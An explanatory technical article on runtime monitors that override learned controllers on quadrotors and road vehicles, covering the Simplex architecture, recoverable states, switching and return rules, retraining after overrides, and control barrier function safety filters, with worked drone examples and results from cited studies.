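# Runtime monitors that override learned controllers on quadrotors and road vehicles

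## Learned controllers and the monitors placed over them

A runtime monitor checks a moving vehicle's state, or the commands on their way to its motors, and can trigger a different command when the current one threatens safety. Engineers place such monitors over learned controllers, which are trained control policies or planners, usually neural networks, whose behaviour nobody has proved safe. An override is any replacement or alteration of the learned controller's command by the safety mechanism. Keeping an unproved controller safe by checking and overriding it in operation is called runtime assurance. Before anyone used this approach on neural networks, engineers developed it for conventional factory and aircraft software that had grown too complicated to verify. Researchers have since applied it to quadrotors (small helicopters with four rotors) and automated cars.

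### The control loop

Quadrotors and road vehicles both run a feedback loop. A state estimator combines sensor measurements into an estimate of the vehicle's position, speed, orientation and rate of turn. In a car, the estimate must also cover nearby road users. A planner then chooses a trajectory, which is a path with times attached, and a controller compares the trajectory with the estimate and computes commands. The actuators (rotors on a quadrotor; steering, brakes and drive motor on a car) turn the commands into forces, the vehicle moves, and the sensors measure again.

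The stages run at very different rates. A quadrotor tips over within a fraction of a second if nothing corrects it, so its innermost loop, from gyroscope to rotor speed, typically runs several hundred to a thousand times a second. The loop that holds its position can be perhaps ten times slower, and the planner is slower again. A car stays upright without such correction, and its steering and braking loops commonly run at tens of cycles a second, up to about a hundred, with perception and planning nearer to ten. These figures are orders of magnitude, and designs vary a good deal. The rates matter because a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers three metres between cycles of a planner that runs ten times a second.

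A learned component can sit almost anywhere in this loop, and its position determines what information a monitor gets. If a network computes motor commands directly, the monitor must keep up with hundreds of commands a second, each of which reveals little about where the vehicle is heading. A network that plans trajectories is easier to supervise because each output covers a few seconds of intended motion. Some systems use a single network to turn camera images into a trajectory. The monitor can still check that trajectory, but if it gets no separate list of obstacles, it needs its own source of information about the surroundings.

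### What testing beforehand leaves open

Without a monitor, engineers would have to establish before deployment that the network is safe. They can come close to checking every case for simple software, but Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013), in *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, called exhaustive offline testing impossible for adaptive, non-deterministic algorithms with nearly infinite numbers of states. Even a rigid-body model of a quadrotor, which describes its motion with twelve numbers, has too many states to test. Dividing each number's range into a hundred steps gives 10^24 combinations, and a computer that tried a million every second would need about 30 billion years. Including a camera, wind or another aircraft would add more combinations.

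Sampling is the usual workaround, but it supports only statistical claims, and safety standards can require extremely low failure rates. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the field, reports that commercial aviation requires the gravest failures to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that rate by flying alone, at the usual 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure.

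Formal verification proves a property for every input in a given set, so it does not depend on sampling, but its methods scale badly to large networks and somebody has to write down the property. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that safety requirements concern objects, distances and rules of behaviour, whereas a perception network takes in pixels. No one has a formula that picks out exactly the images containing a pedestrian. They also think that common substitutes, such as accuracy scores, varied test inputs or the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, give limited evidence about the behaviour of the whole vehicle, because information and assumptions get lost at each boundary between sensing, planning and action.

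Developers retrain networks often, which makes verification harder because a proof about one set of weights does not carry over to the next. A runtime mechanism that makes no assumptions about the network avoids this problem. Engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the controller changes, which Hobbs and colleagues count among the approach's main attractions.

### The Simplex architecture

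The standard form of such a mechanism is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. An untrusted controller operates the vehicle under normal conditions. A fallback controller, which is simpler and better verified, can take over. A decision module, which is the runtime monitor in this design, chooses which of the two is in control. The untrusted controller is also called the advanced, complex or primary controller, and the fallback is also called the safe, baseline, backup, recovery or high-assurance controller.

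Simplex began as an answer to a problem with factory software. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described plants that kept outdated programs running because any change might stop production. Running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote did not help. If engineers upgraded one copy out of three, the other two outvoted it. Upgrading two meant that a bug in the new version would make the system fail. Sha and colleagues therefore proposed pairing programs that behave differently but meet the same safety requirements. They compared this to the oxygen mask in an airliner, which is not as good as a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive. Other computers then check what a controller does to the machine, not how it computes.

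Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls unless a controller keeps moving its base. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that these changes could improve performance but never degrade it. They give no count of trials, so this is more a demonstration than a measurement, but a controller that strangers can sabotage is a reasonable stand-in for an untrusted one.

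The publications that later work usually cites came a few years afterwards. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a vapour deposition process used in making semiconductors. The same four described it for a wider engineering readership in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998). Sha's *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001) gave the idea its motto. According to Foo's lecture slides on that article, its main point is that reliability depends less on how diverse the redundant components are than on having one simple, reliable core that secures the critical functions. The term "run time assurance" has a separate origin, which Clark and colleagues trace to flight control work by Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin around 2002. They note that the concept closely resembled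 Simplex.

Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the data flow. Sensor readings go to a program that maintains the software's picture of the vehicle and its environment. Both controllers read that picture, and each computes a command. The decision module forwards one command to the actuators and records it in the picture so that the next prediction takes account of it. Crenshaw notes that the design suits only tasks that divide into a minimum the vehicle must always achieve and extras that are desirable. Quadrotor racing divides well into not crashing and flying fast. Motorway driving is a harder case because stopping in a live lane is hardly a safe minimum.

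The untrusted part of this scheme can be any kind of software, so it could be a neural network. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues applied the scheme to controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports tests on a pendulum and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. The monitor in these tests can examine the state of the system, the behaviour of the networks, or both. Zheng and colleagues still choose Simplex as the runtime layer in their plan for vehicles that use large language and vision models.

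### Alarm, replacement, correction

On detecting danger, a monitor can raise an alarm, replace the controller, or correct the one command that causes the trouble.

A near-accident in May 2016 shows the difference between a system that warns and one that takes control. Hobbs and colleagues recount how a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warning gave the altitude and then the order to pull up, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000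 feet above the ground. Engineers now use the same mechanism to override neural networks, which take the pilot's place as the untrusted controller.

An alarm is only useful if someone or something can act on it. In 2013 Clark and colleagues observed that Google's experimental car had driven more than 100,000 miles with a person on board to intervene, as California law then required. They noted that a driverless version would need a certified algorithm to take that person's place. In a vehicle with nobody at the controls, an alarm is useful mainly for triggering an automatic response.

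When Simplex intervenes, the fallback controller takes over completely. A safety filter intervenes less drastically, by correcting the learned controller's command. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general mechanism as a function that takes the current state and the desired command, u_des, and returns an actual command, u_act. The function must keep the vehicle within its safety constraints and, subject to that, keep u_act as close as possible to u_des. For example, if a network outputs a command to drive at full speed towards a wall, the filter may let the vehicle approach more slowly.

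### The argument and its four premises

What makes runtime assurance attractive is that it promises a safe vehicle without any proof about the network. The promise is conditional. A vehicle with an untrusted controller is safe if all of the following hold:

1. The monitor knows the state of the vehicle and its surroundings well enough.
2. The monitor's model covers how the vehicle and its surroundings can actually behave.
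3. The fallback controller works from every state in which the monitor may call on it.
4. The override arrives in time.

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the vehicle safe from that state onward. Suppose the vehicle starts in a recoverable state. At each check, the monitor accepts the learned controller's command only if the vehicle will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and it can keep the vehicle safe because the current state is recoverable. Either way, the vehicle is safe until the next check, where the same reasoning applies. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the learned controller is, because the monitor checks every command. Hobbs and colleagues state that a mechanism whose output is always verifiably safe keeps the whole system safe for all time, whatever the primary controller does.

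Each premise can fail, as the Simplex literature acknowledges fairly openly. Crenshaw notes that the pendulum, which survived every bug its audience wrote, would not have survived a faulty sensor, because the monitor and both controllers depend on the same information about the world. In the laboratory where she worked, small networked cars located by a vision system kept colliding. After her redesign, the system reported their positions correctly at least 99% of the time and included a confidence level, so that a car could stop when its position was in doubt. That is a good result for a laboratory but a weak one for a road, because at ten reports a second, a 1% error rate means a wrong report every ten seconds on average. A learned perception system can reintroduce the same weakness. If the monitor relies on a network to detect obstacles, the vehicle's safety depends on that network, regardless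 of the safety argument for the controller.

The second premise is that the real vehicle behaves much as its model predicts. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system deviates from it significantly. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the vehicle's dynamics, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. A chipped propeller, for example, can make a quadrotor fly differently from the model used in the proof. The model also assumes an operational domain, meaning the conditions for which engineers designed and assessed the vehicle and its monitor.

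The third premise requires the vehicle to be recoverable at the moment of takeover, not merely unharmed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. The fourth premise concerns timing. A monitor checks at intervals, called the decision period, and some reaction delay always passes between the onset of a hazard and the moment the fallback command takes physical effect. Faulty software can lengthen the delay by using too much processor time. To prevent this, Sha and colleagues suggested in their 1995 design that the safety controller have a higher priority than the code it protects against.

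Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance is meant to add to confidence in the primary controller and cannot fully replace it. This is likely because the guarantee, although it covers any controller, depends on assumptions that hold only most of the time in practice. A poor controller repeatedly drives the vehicle to the edge of the recoverable states, and each time a sensor error or a late command could prevent recovery.

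### Why not leave the fallback in charge

Engineers use a learned controller, even when they trust the fallback more, because the learned one performs better. A fallback that kept a quadrotor on the ground or a car parked would satisfy nearly any safety requirement but be useless, and even a fallback that does some of the job does it badly. Crenshaw describes a Simplex prototype for controlling a model submarine's depth in which the simple controller was robust but performed poorly, while the complex one performed better but occasionally issued faulty commands. A monitor is therefore worthwhile only if it leaves the learned controller in charge most of the time.

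Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance lets designers avoid the usual trade-off between performance and safety. This is true of the design work, since one team can tune the network for speed while another proves properties of the fallback. In operation, however, a wider safety margin leaves the learned controller less room. Crenshaw gives illustrative numbers for a car on a walled track. The software can determine the car's position to within 0.25 metres. The simple controller must keep the car at least 0.5 metres from the wall, but the complex controller may operate only while the car is at least 0.75 metres away. On a track three metres wide, ignoring the width of the car, a learned controller in that role could use the middle 1.5 metres instead of 2. Poorer sensors, a vaguer model or slower computers would all require a wider margin.

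A monitor with too thin a margin will miss hazards, while one with too thick a margin will produce false overrides, taking control when the learned controller would have stayed safe. False overrides can be harmful too. In the traditional Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues point out, the fallback stays in control permanently after the first switch, so a single false override ends the mission. On a road, unnecessary hard braking can cause a collision.

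## Recoverable states and the decision to take control away

The latest moment at which a monitor can usefully take control depends on what the fallback controller can still achieve from there.

### Safe, unsafe and recoverable states

An unsafe state is one that breaks a safety requirement, such as a drone touching a wall. Every other state is safe, meaning only that nothing has gone wrong yet. A safe state is also recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the vehicle safe from then on.

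Suppose a drone flies straight at a wall at 8 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) = 64/12 ≈ 5.33 metres to stop, where v is its speed and b its braking deceleration. Six metres from the wall, the drone is both safe and recoverable. Five metres from the wall, it is still safe but no longer recoverable, because it would hit the wall at 2 m/s even with full braking.

Authors name these sets differently. Hobbs and colleagues use "constraint set" for the states that meet the requirements and "safe set" for a subset in which the vehicle can remain. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) uses "admissible" for the first and "recoverable" for the second.

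Phan and colleagues define the recoverable set, R, as the largest set of safe states from which the fallback controller's command always keeps the vehicle in R at the next step. The fallback can therefore keep the vehicle safe indefinitely from any state in R.

Each fallback has its own recoverable set. A drone that can only brake needs those 5.33 metres, but one that can also swerve might recover from closer in. Mehmood and colleagues therefore designed a fallback that ignores the mission and moves towards safer states as fast as it can, which lets the learned controller stay in control for longer. This has a limit, because from some states no controller could prevent a collision.

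The fallback controller on Phan and colleagues' simulated rover starts by braking as hard as it can. A state is recoverable if the distance to the nearest obstacle is at least the sum of the braking distance, 0.2 metres of clearance, and one centimetre for anything that protrudes between the sensors' lines of sight. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, this sum is 0.41 metres.

### The switching rule

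The vehicle keeps moving between checks, so the monitor lets the learned command through only if every state the vehicle could reach before the next check is recoverable.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to check that the vehicle will stay in R. If the model predicts a single outcome for each command, the monitor can simulate the proposed command for one decision period and find where the vehicle ends up. If wind or other uncertainty allows several outcomes, it can compute the whole reachable set. It can also ignore the proposed command, shrink R by the furthest the state could move in one period, and switch controllers whenever the vehicle is outside the smaller set. This method takes little computation during operation, but it is cautious because it always assumes the worst command. All three methods can reject a harmless command, but they must not accept one that leads out of R.

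A monitor that takes control too early can be a nuisance, and Hobbs and colleagues describe how the designers of the F-16's ground-collision system tried to measure how early is too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still work. This left a short window in which an override would be both effective and acceptable to pilots.

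### Why the rule gives a guarantee

Now that R and the switching rule are defined, the earlier argument can be written as a proof by induction. Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be the vehicle's states at successive checks.

1. The vehicle starts in a recoverable state, so x₀ is in R.
2. Suppose that xₖ, the state at some check, is in R. If the monitor passes the learned command, it has already established that every state up to and including xₖ₊₁ is in R.
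3. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback acts from xₖ. Since xₖ is in R, the fallback keeps the vehicle in R until the next check.
4. In both cases xₖ₊₁ is in R, and the argument repeats. R contains no unsafe state, so the vehicle never enters one.

In step 2, the monitor applies its rule to an estimate of xₖ, which has to be good enough (premise 1), and computes the reachable states from a model, which has to cover what the vehicle and its surroundings can do (premise 2). Step 3 requires a fallback that works from every state in R (premise 3) and assumes that it takes over at xₖ, not later (premise 4). If the override is delayed, the monitor has to check reachable states that much further ahead. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers know the full state, but concede in a footnote that reconstructing it from past measurements is error-prone.

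The rule is also demanding because it applies to every state, including those between checks. Phan and colleagues model motion in discrete steps, so their proof covers only the states at the checks. Hobbs and colleagues point out that testing a predicted trajectory at sampled points doesn't strictly prove that the vehicle stays safe between them, although they consider it sufficient for most practical purposes.

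Mehmood and colleagues extended the proof to groups of vehicles. Each vehicle runs its own Simplex monitor, and each pair of neighbours shares responsibility for avoiding a collision equally. The proof requires every vehicle to follow the scheme, and in their flocking example each one must also accurately sense the positions and velocities of the others nearby. That is a reasonable assumption for a fleet with one owner, but it does not hold on a road where other people are driving.

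### A drone and a wall

The drone example shows how quickly delay enlarges the margin. Suppose the learned controller can accelerate at up to a = 6 m/s², and let τ be the longest time from one check until braking takes effect, including the wait for the next check and all other delays. In the worst case, the drone accelerates towards the wall for the whole of τ. It covers vτ + ½aτ² in that time and reaches a speed of v + aτ, from which it needs (v + aτ)²/2b to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at the distance

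d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b.

| Delay τ | Distance covered during the delay | Speed when braking starts | Braking distance | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 8.0 m/s | 5.33 m | 5.33 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.83 m | 8.6 m/s | 6.16 m | 6.99 m |
| 0.2 s | 1.72 m | 9.2 m/s | 7.05 m | 8.77 m |

A delay of a tenth of a second adds 1.66 metres to the stopping distance, twice what the drone covers in that time. The added distance equals (1 + a/b)(vτ + ½aτ²). When the drone can accelerate as hard as it can brake, half of this is distance covered during the delay and half is extra braking distance from the speed gained. If a designer ignored the delay and used 5.33 metres, the drone could pass a check at 5.34 metres from the wall, accelerate for another tenth of a second and hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

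If the monitor checks the proposed command and the drone will only coast, it can set a = 0 and wait until 6.13 metres to override, which gives the learned controller another 0.86 metres.

A common shortcut, used by Mehmood and colleagues, gives too small a margin in this example. They measure how far a state lies inside R with a function h, which is positive in R and zero at its boundary. They multiply the fastest rate at which h could currently fall by the decision period, and switch when h is smaller than the result. For the drone, h is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, and the shortcut gives a margin of 1.60 metres when 1.66 is needed. The margin is too small because the drone speeds up during the period, so h falls faster at the end than at the start. With checks every hundredth of a second, the error would be under a millimetre, but with slower checks the designer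 should add an allowance for it.

### A quadrotor that learned in flight

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) tested the rule severely by starting a quadrotor in mid-air with an untrained controller, every weight set to zero. Its task was to alternate between hovering 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres above the floor. They had calculated in advance, for each height and vertical speed, how close the vehicle would come to the floor or ceiling under the fallback's best possible control, with unmodelled forces accelerating it in the worst direction by up to 1.5 m/s². The learned controller flew the vehicle as long as this worst-case margin was positive, and the fallback took over when the margin reached zero. Fisac and colleagues call such a law least-restrictive because it overrides the learned controller only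 at the boundary, where the margin is zero.

The quadrotor never crashed, although the untrained controller initially let it drop. At the boundary the fallback commanded full thrust, and the vehicle came to a hover a small distance above the floor. Control then switched rapidly between the two controllers for some time. After about 40 seconds the learned controller climbed towards its target. By 60 seconds it was roughly following the reference, and the fallback overrode it only during steep descents.

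Conditions were favourable because a motion-capture system supplied the position, leaving little doubt about where the vehicle was, and a separate onboard controller kept it level. This reduced the safety problem to two variables, height and vertical speed. The learned controller was a linear formula rather than a neural network, but the override would work the same way for either.

Fisac and colleagues then tested what happens when the model is wrong. They allowed for unmodelled accelerations of up to 2 m/s² on a lighter quadrotor, and about 45 seconds into the flight they started a fan on the floor. With the ordinary switching rule, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly. In another run, the monitor also compared the measured accelerations with the model, and switched to the fallback when confidence that the assumed bound still held fell too low. The quadrotor then stayed away from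 the disturbed air near the floor.

The same confidence check helped when the system recomputed its recoverable set in flight. After ten seconds it had too little data, so it underestimated the disturbances and produced a set that was too large. The check kept the quadrotor away from the ground until a new calculation, based on 20 seconds of flight, corrected the set. But the check only tests the model at the vehicle's current state, and a recovery may pass through states where the model is less accurate. Fisac and colleagues therefore claim only a local guarantee for the check.

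### Giving control back

According to Phan and colleagues, only a person could re-enable a controller after an override in the original Simplex design. A drone in the middle of a mission has to re-enable its controller automatically. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched monitors, which return control as soon as the condition that triggered the override clears, from latched monitors, which wait for a separate release condition. The F-16 system is latched and holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

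An unlatched monitor can switch control back and forth between the learned controller and the fallback. Suppose τ = 0.1 s and, at one check, the drone is 6.95 metres from the wall and moving at 8 m/s. This is just inside the switching distance, so the fallback brakes at once. A tenth of a second later the drone is 6.18 metres away and has slowed to 7.4 m/s. At that speed the switching distance is only 6.10 metres, so the monitor returns control. The learned controller accelerates back to 8 m/s, and the next check triggers another override.

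Engineers call this rapid alternation chatter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make passengers uncomfortable. In Fisac and colleagues' first flight, it also slowed learning, because the data gathered during constant interference contained little information about how the learned controller flew by itself. Alternating between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable alone, because each switch may come before the previous disturbance has died down.

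Chatter does not invalidate the induction, because the monitor applies the same rule at every check. Phan and colleagues say the choice of return condition does not affect safety, provided that the condition never holds in a state where the monitor would have to switch again immediately. This is correct if the four premises hold, but chatter keeps the vehicle at the edge of R, where a failure of any premise matters most.

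The usual way to prevent repeated overrides is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. Mehmood and colleagues require a margin m times as large as the one that triggers an override, with m greater than one. At top speed, Phan and colleagues' rover switches to its fallback controller about 0.49 metres from an obstacle. It returns control to the learned controller only when nothing is within 0.81 metres, which ensures that at least four checks, or 0.4 seconds, pass before another override.

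For other systems, Phan and colleagues simulated the learned controller several steps ahead and returned control to it if the simulation triggered no override. They consider this less conservative than the rule in SOTER, a robot programming framework that returns control only if the vehicle would stay safe for the next two time steps whatever the controller does.

A stricter condition keeps the weaker fallback controller in control for longer. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports this effect in three test configurations. In the first, the fallback was in control for 56 time steps with a margin of m = 2, 88 with m = 3 and 128 with m = 4. The other two showed similar increases.

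### A delivery robot with a 12.45-second wait

The alternative to a stricter region is a minimum dwell time, a period for which the fallback must stay in control before the learned controller can return. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies one to a wheeled robot that delivers parcels along a pavement two metres wide. The robot must stay within one metre of its planned path. Its learned controller was trained by reinforcement learning on recorded driving data. Its fallback is pure pursuit, a simple method that steers towards a point on the path one metre ahead, with speed capped at 0.5 m/s.

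To find the states from which this fallback works, the researchers simulated it from 11,907 starting positions and orientations on each of 100 random paths, almost 1.2 million runs in all. They counted a run as successful if the robot came within 0.1 metres of the path and stayed there for 1.5 seconds. Within the region they judged recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. They subtracted the 0.05 metres it can travel in one control period and set the switching boundary at 0.631 metres. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, which became the dwell time. This wait applies only to the return of control, so the fallback can still take over immediately, as the proof requires.

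Jäger and colleagues then tested the design in simulation, running it 30 times on each of two tracks. They used both the fully trained controller and one whose training they had stopped early to provoke unsafe behaviour.

| Controller | Square track: largest deviation | Square track: mean speed | Curved track: largest deviation | Curved track: mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s | 0.202 m | 0.498 m/s |
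| Trained, no monitor | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s | 0.227 m | 0.544 m/s |
| Trained, with monitor | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s | 0.192 m | 0.543 m/s |
| Part-trained, no monitor | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s | 2.875 m | 0.784 m/s |
| Part-trained, with monitor | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s | 0.589 m | 0.589 m/s |

With the monitor, neither controller broke the one-metre limit on the square track. Without it, even the fully trained controller did. But the part-trained controller still came within 6.4 centimetres of the limit with the monitor running, far beyond the 0.681 metres that the analysis had given as the worst case. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the track's sharp turns, which created situations that their analysis had not covered. The third premise had therefore failed, and the robot stayed within bounds because the limit happened to be looser than the predicted worst case. The problem had not appeared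 in over a million simulations because none of them included turns of this kind.

On the gentle curves, the trained controller kept nearly all its speed advantage over the fallback. But on the square track, the monitored robot averaged 0.492 m/s, while the fallback alone averaged 0.490 m/s with a smaller deviation, so the learned controller contributed almost nothing. The dwell time of 12.45 seconds explains much of this. At half a metre per second, the robot travels about 6.2 metres in that time, and the straights between corners were only 7.5 to 10 metres long. Jäger and colleagues suggest using an average dwell time, which would permit some quick returns if others are slow but would need closer monitoring. They also ran the design on a real robot, though they describe these field tests as preliminary.

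### Retraining the network after an override

A learned controller that gets control back unchanged may well repeat its mistake, so Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The network continues to propose commands, but the vehicle does not carry them out. A simulation predicts where each command would have led, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the vehicle out of the recoverable set. The penalty for the rover was 20,000 points, twice the reward for reaching its target.

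The researchers ran the simulated rover 10,000 times in a fixed field of 12 obstacles. The monitor intervened in 456 runs, and in those the fallback was in control for an average of about 156 time steps, or nearly 16 seconds. They then tested successive versions of the network from the same 1,000 starting positions. The original version issued a command that would have triggered an override in 100 runs, and the retrained one in 8. Runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more samples of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 retraining updates, probably because those updates concentrated on situations the rover had met.

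In a separate pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues compared two ways of handling rejected commands during training. In the first, the fallback's command replaced each dangerous one, and the network learned from the replacement. Networks trained this way produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks that learned from their own rejected commands, with a penalty attached, produced none. A monitor that corrects a network during training without penalizing it can therefore leave the network dependent on the monitor.

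Retraining also takes time, but perhaps not much. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, retraining on an ordinary laptop finished an average of 0.285 milliseconds after the system was ready to return control. Retraining reduces how often the vehicle needs its monitor, but the monitor is still worth keeping because it was needed in 8 of 1,000 runs even after retraining.

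### Blending two controllers

A full switch can be abrupt even if it happens only once. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, proposed mixing the two controllers' commands instead. On their one-tenth-scale car, a neural network computed a steering command from camera images, and a conventional lane-detection program computed another. The car steered by a weighted average of the two, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose the weights for each part of the track. The car left the track 60% less often than with the network alone.

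The conventional program was too unreliable to be a good fallback. In curves it was dependable only up to 0.35 m/s, and at 0.65 m/s it left the track ten times in ten laps, against eight for the network. Averaging is sensible when two fallible controllers make different mistakes, but the conventional program's learned steering weight never exceeded 20% in any recorded situation. The car therefore had no controller that could take over completely in an emergency. Ramakrishna and colleagues accept this and restrict the method to systems that can tolerate occasional violations.

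Blending the learned controller's command with the fallback's invalidates the proof, because step 3 of the induction holds only if the vehicle executes the fallback's command unchanged. The average of a safe command and an unsafe one can be unsafe, and so can the average of two safe ones. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command drives the vehicle straight into the tree.

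A designer can keep the proof valid by treating the blended command as untrusted. The monitor checks it by the usual rule, and if it fails, the fallback takes over completely. The drone could then start mixing in some braking ten metres from the wall. If this slowed it to 6 m/s, its switching distance with τ = 0.1 s would fall from 6.99 metres to 4.26, and it might never need the abrupt switch. If the learned controller's commands outweighed the braking and kept the drone at 8 m/s, the monitor would still trigger full braking at 6.99 metres.

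## Correcting a single command instead of replacing the controller

If a drone flies diagonally towards a wall, a safety filter can slow its approach without affecting its motion along the wall. Filters for quadrotors usually rely on a control barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative in the safe set. This function gives a condition that each command must meet to keep the drone in that set.

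### The barrier condition and the nearest permitted command

Let h be the barrier function. Forbidding h to fall at all would keep the vehicle safe, but a drone could then never approach anything. The usual condition lets h fall, but more slowly as it nears zero:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and the gain α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a positive h never reaches zero. Suppose a drone could set its speed towards a wall directly, and let h be its distance from the wall. The condition then becomes a speed limit of αh. With α = 2 per second, the drone may approach at up to 6 m/s when three metres away and up to 2 m/s when one metre away.

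In the usual vehicle models the command u enters ḣ linearly, so the condition has the form a·u ≥ b, where a and b depend only on the current state. The filter takes the learned controller's command, u_des, and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to a·u ≥ b for every obstacle, with u within the actuators' limits.

Engineers call this a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, and computers solve such problems quickly. If u_des meets every constraint, the filter returns it unchanged. If it violates the constraint for a single obstacle and the actuator limits play no part, the answer is a formula:

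u_act = u_des + a(b − a·u_des)/‖a‖²

This correction is the smallest change to the command that meets the constraint. For a round obstacle, the vector *a* points from the obstacle's centre to the drone, so the correction pushes the drone directly away from the obstacle.

### Why distance needs a higher-order condition

A quadrotor accelerates sideways by tilting, and it tilts by running some rotors faster than others. If h is the distance to a wall, ḣ depends on the current velocity, which no command can change instantly. The command therefore does not appear in the barrier condition, so the monitor cannot use that condition to correct it.

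The remedy is to apply the condition twice. Let v be the closing speed and u the commanded acceleration towards the wall, so that ḣ = −v and ḧ = −u. Define a second function, ψ = ḣ + α₁h, and require ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ. Written out, this is

ḧ + (α₁ + α₂)ḣ + α₁α₂h ≥ 0.

With both gains equal to 2, it becomes −u − 4v + 4h ≥ 0, or

u ≤ 4h − 4v.

The filter now has a limit on acceleration. The guarantee requires both h and ψ to be non-negative at the start, so the drone's initial closing speed must not exceed 2h.

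An acceleration command is still idealised, because the drone needs time to tilt. *FastBridge* (Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter, 2026) compared the acceleration such a filter commands with the acceleration a simulated quadrotor achieves. The difference was small below 1 m/s but grew rapidly with speed. The drone still avoided every obstacle, but with almost no clearance to spare.

In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) avoid this mismatch by filtering thrust and torque directly. Total thrust first appears in the second derivative of h, but torque appears only in the fourth, so they apply the barrier condition four times. To include both in one constraint, they treat the second derivative of thrust as the command and integrate it twice to recover the thrust.

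Liu and colleagues ran their filter 250 times a second on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer on board the quadrotor. In three flights among nine cylindrical obstacles, with a motion-capture system supplying its position, the drone hit nothing. The underlying controller, a conventional one that repeatedly optimised a short plan, ignored the obstacles, so all the avoidance came from the filter. They put the closest approach at about 5.5 centimetres, but by their formula for h, the drone came within about half a centimetre of the padded boundary around an obstacle, so most of the physical clearance came from the padding.

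In 300 simulated trials the drone never collided, but in 39 of them it stopped at an obstacle and never reached its goal. This deadlock is a known weakness of barrier filters. When a drone heads straight at the centre of a round obstacle, the nearest permitted command is to brake, and nothing in the quadratic program steers it around the obstacle.

### When the drone cannot brake hard enough

Suppose the drone is three metres from the wall and closing at 5 m/s. It meets the starting conditions, since 5 is less than 2h = 6. The limit u ≤ 4h − 4v is then −8, so the filter requires braking at 8 m/s². If the drone can brake at only 6 m/s², the quadratic program has no solution, which engineers call infeasibility. The drone is not in immediate danger, though, because braking at 6 m/s² would stop it in 25/12 ≈ 2.08 metres. After 0.27 seconds of full braking, it would be 1.85 metres from the wall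 and moving at 3.4 m/s, and the filter would no longer require more braking than the drone can deliver.

The opposite error is more serious. The gains determine how fast h may fall without regard to what the rotors can do, so the set they define can include unrecoverable states. At five metres and 9 m/s, for example, the drone also meets the starting conditions, but it needs 6.75 metres to stop.

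Choosing the gains is therefore part of the safety design. If a drone would coast towards the wall at v = 8 m/s without the filter, and both gains equal α, the filter starts braking at a distance of 2v/α. The hardest braking it needs is αv/e, where e ≈ 2.718.

| Both gains | Distance at which braking starts | Hardest braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 16 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| 2 per second | 8 m | 5.9 m/s² |
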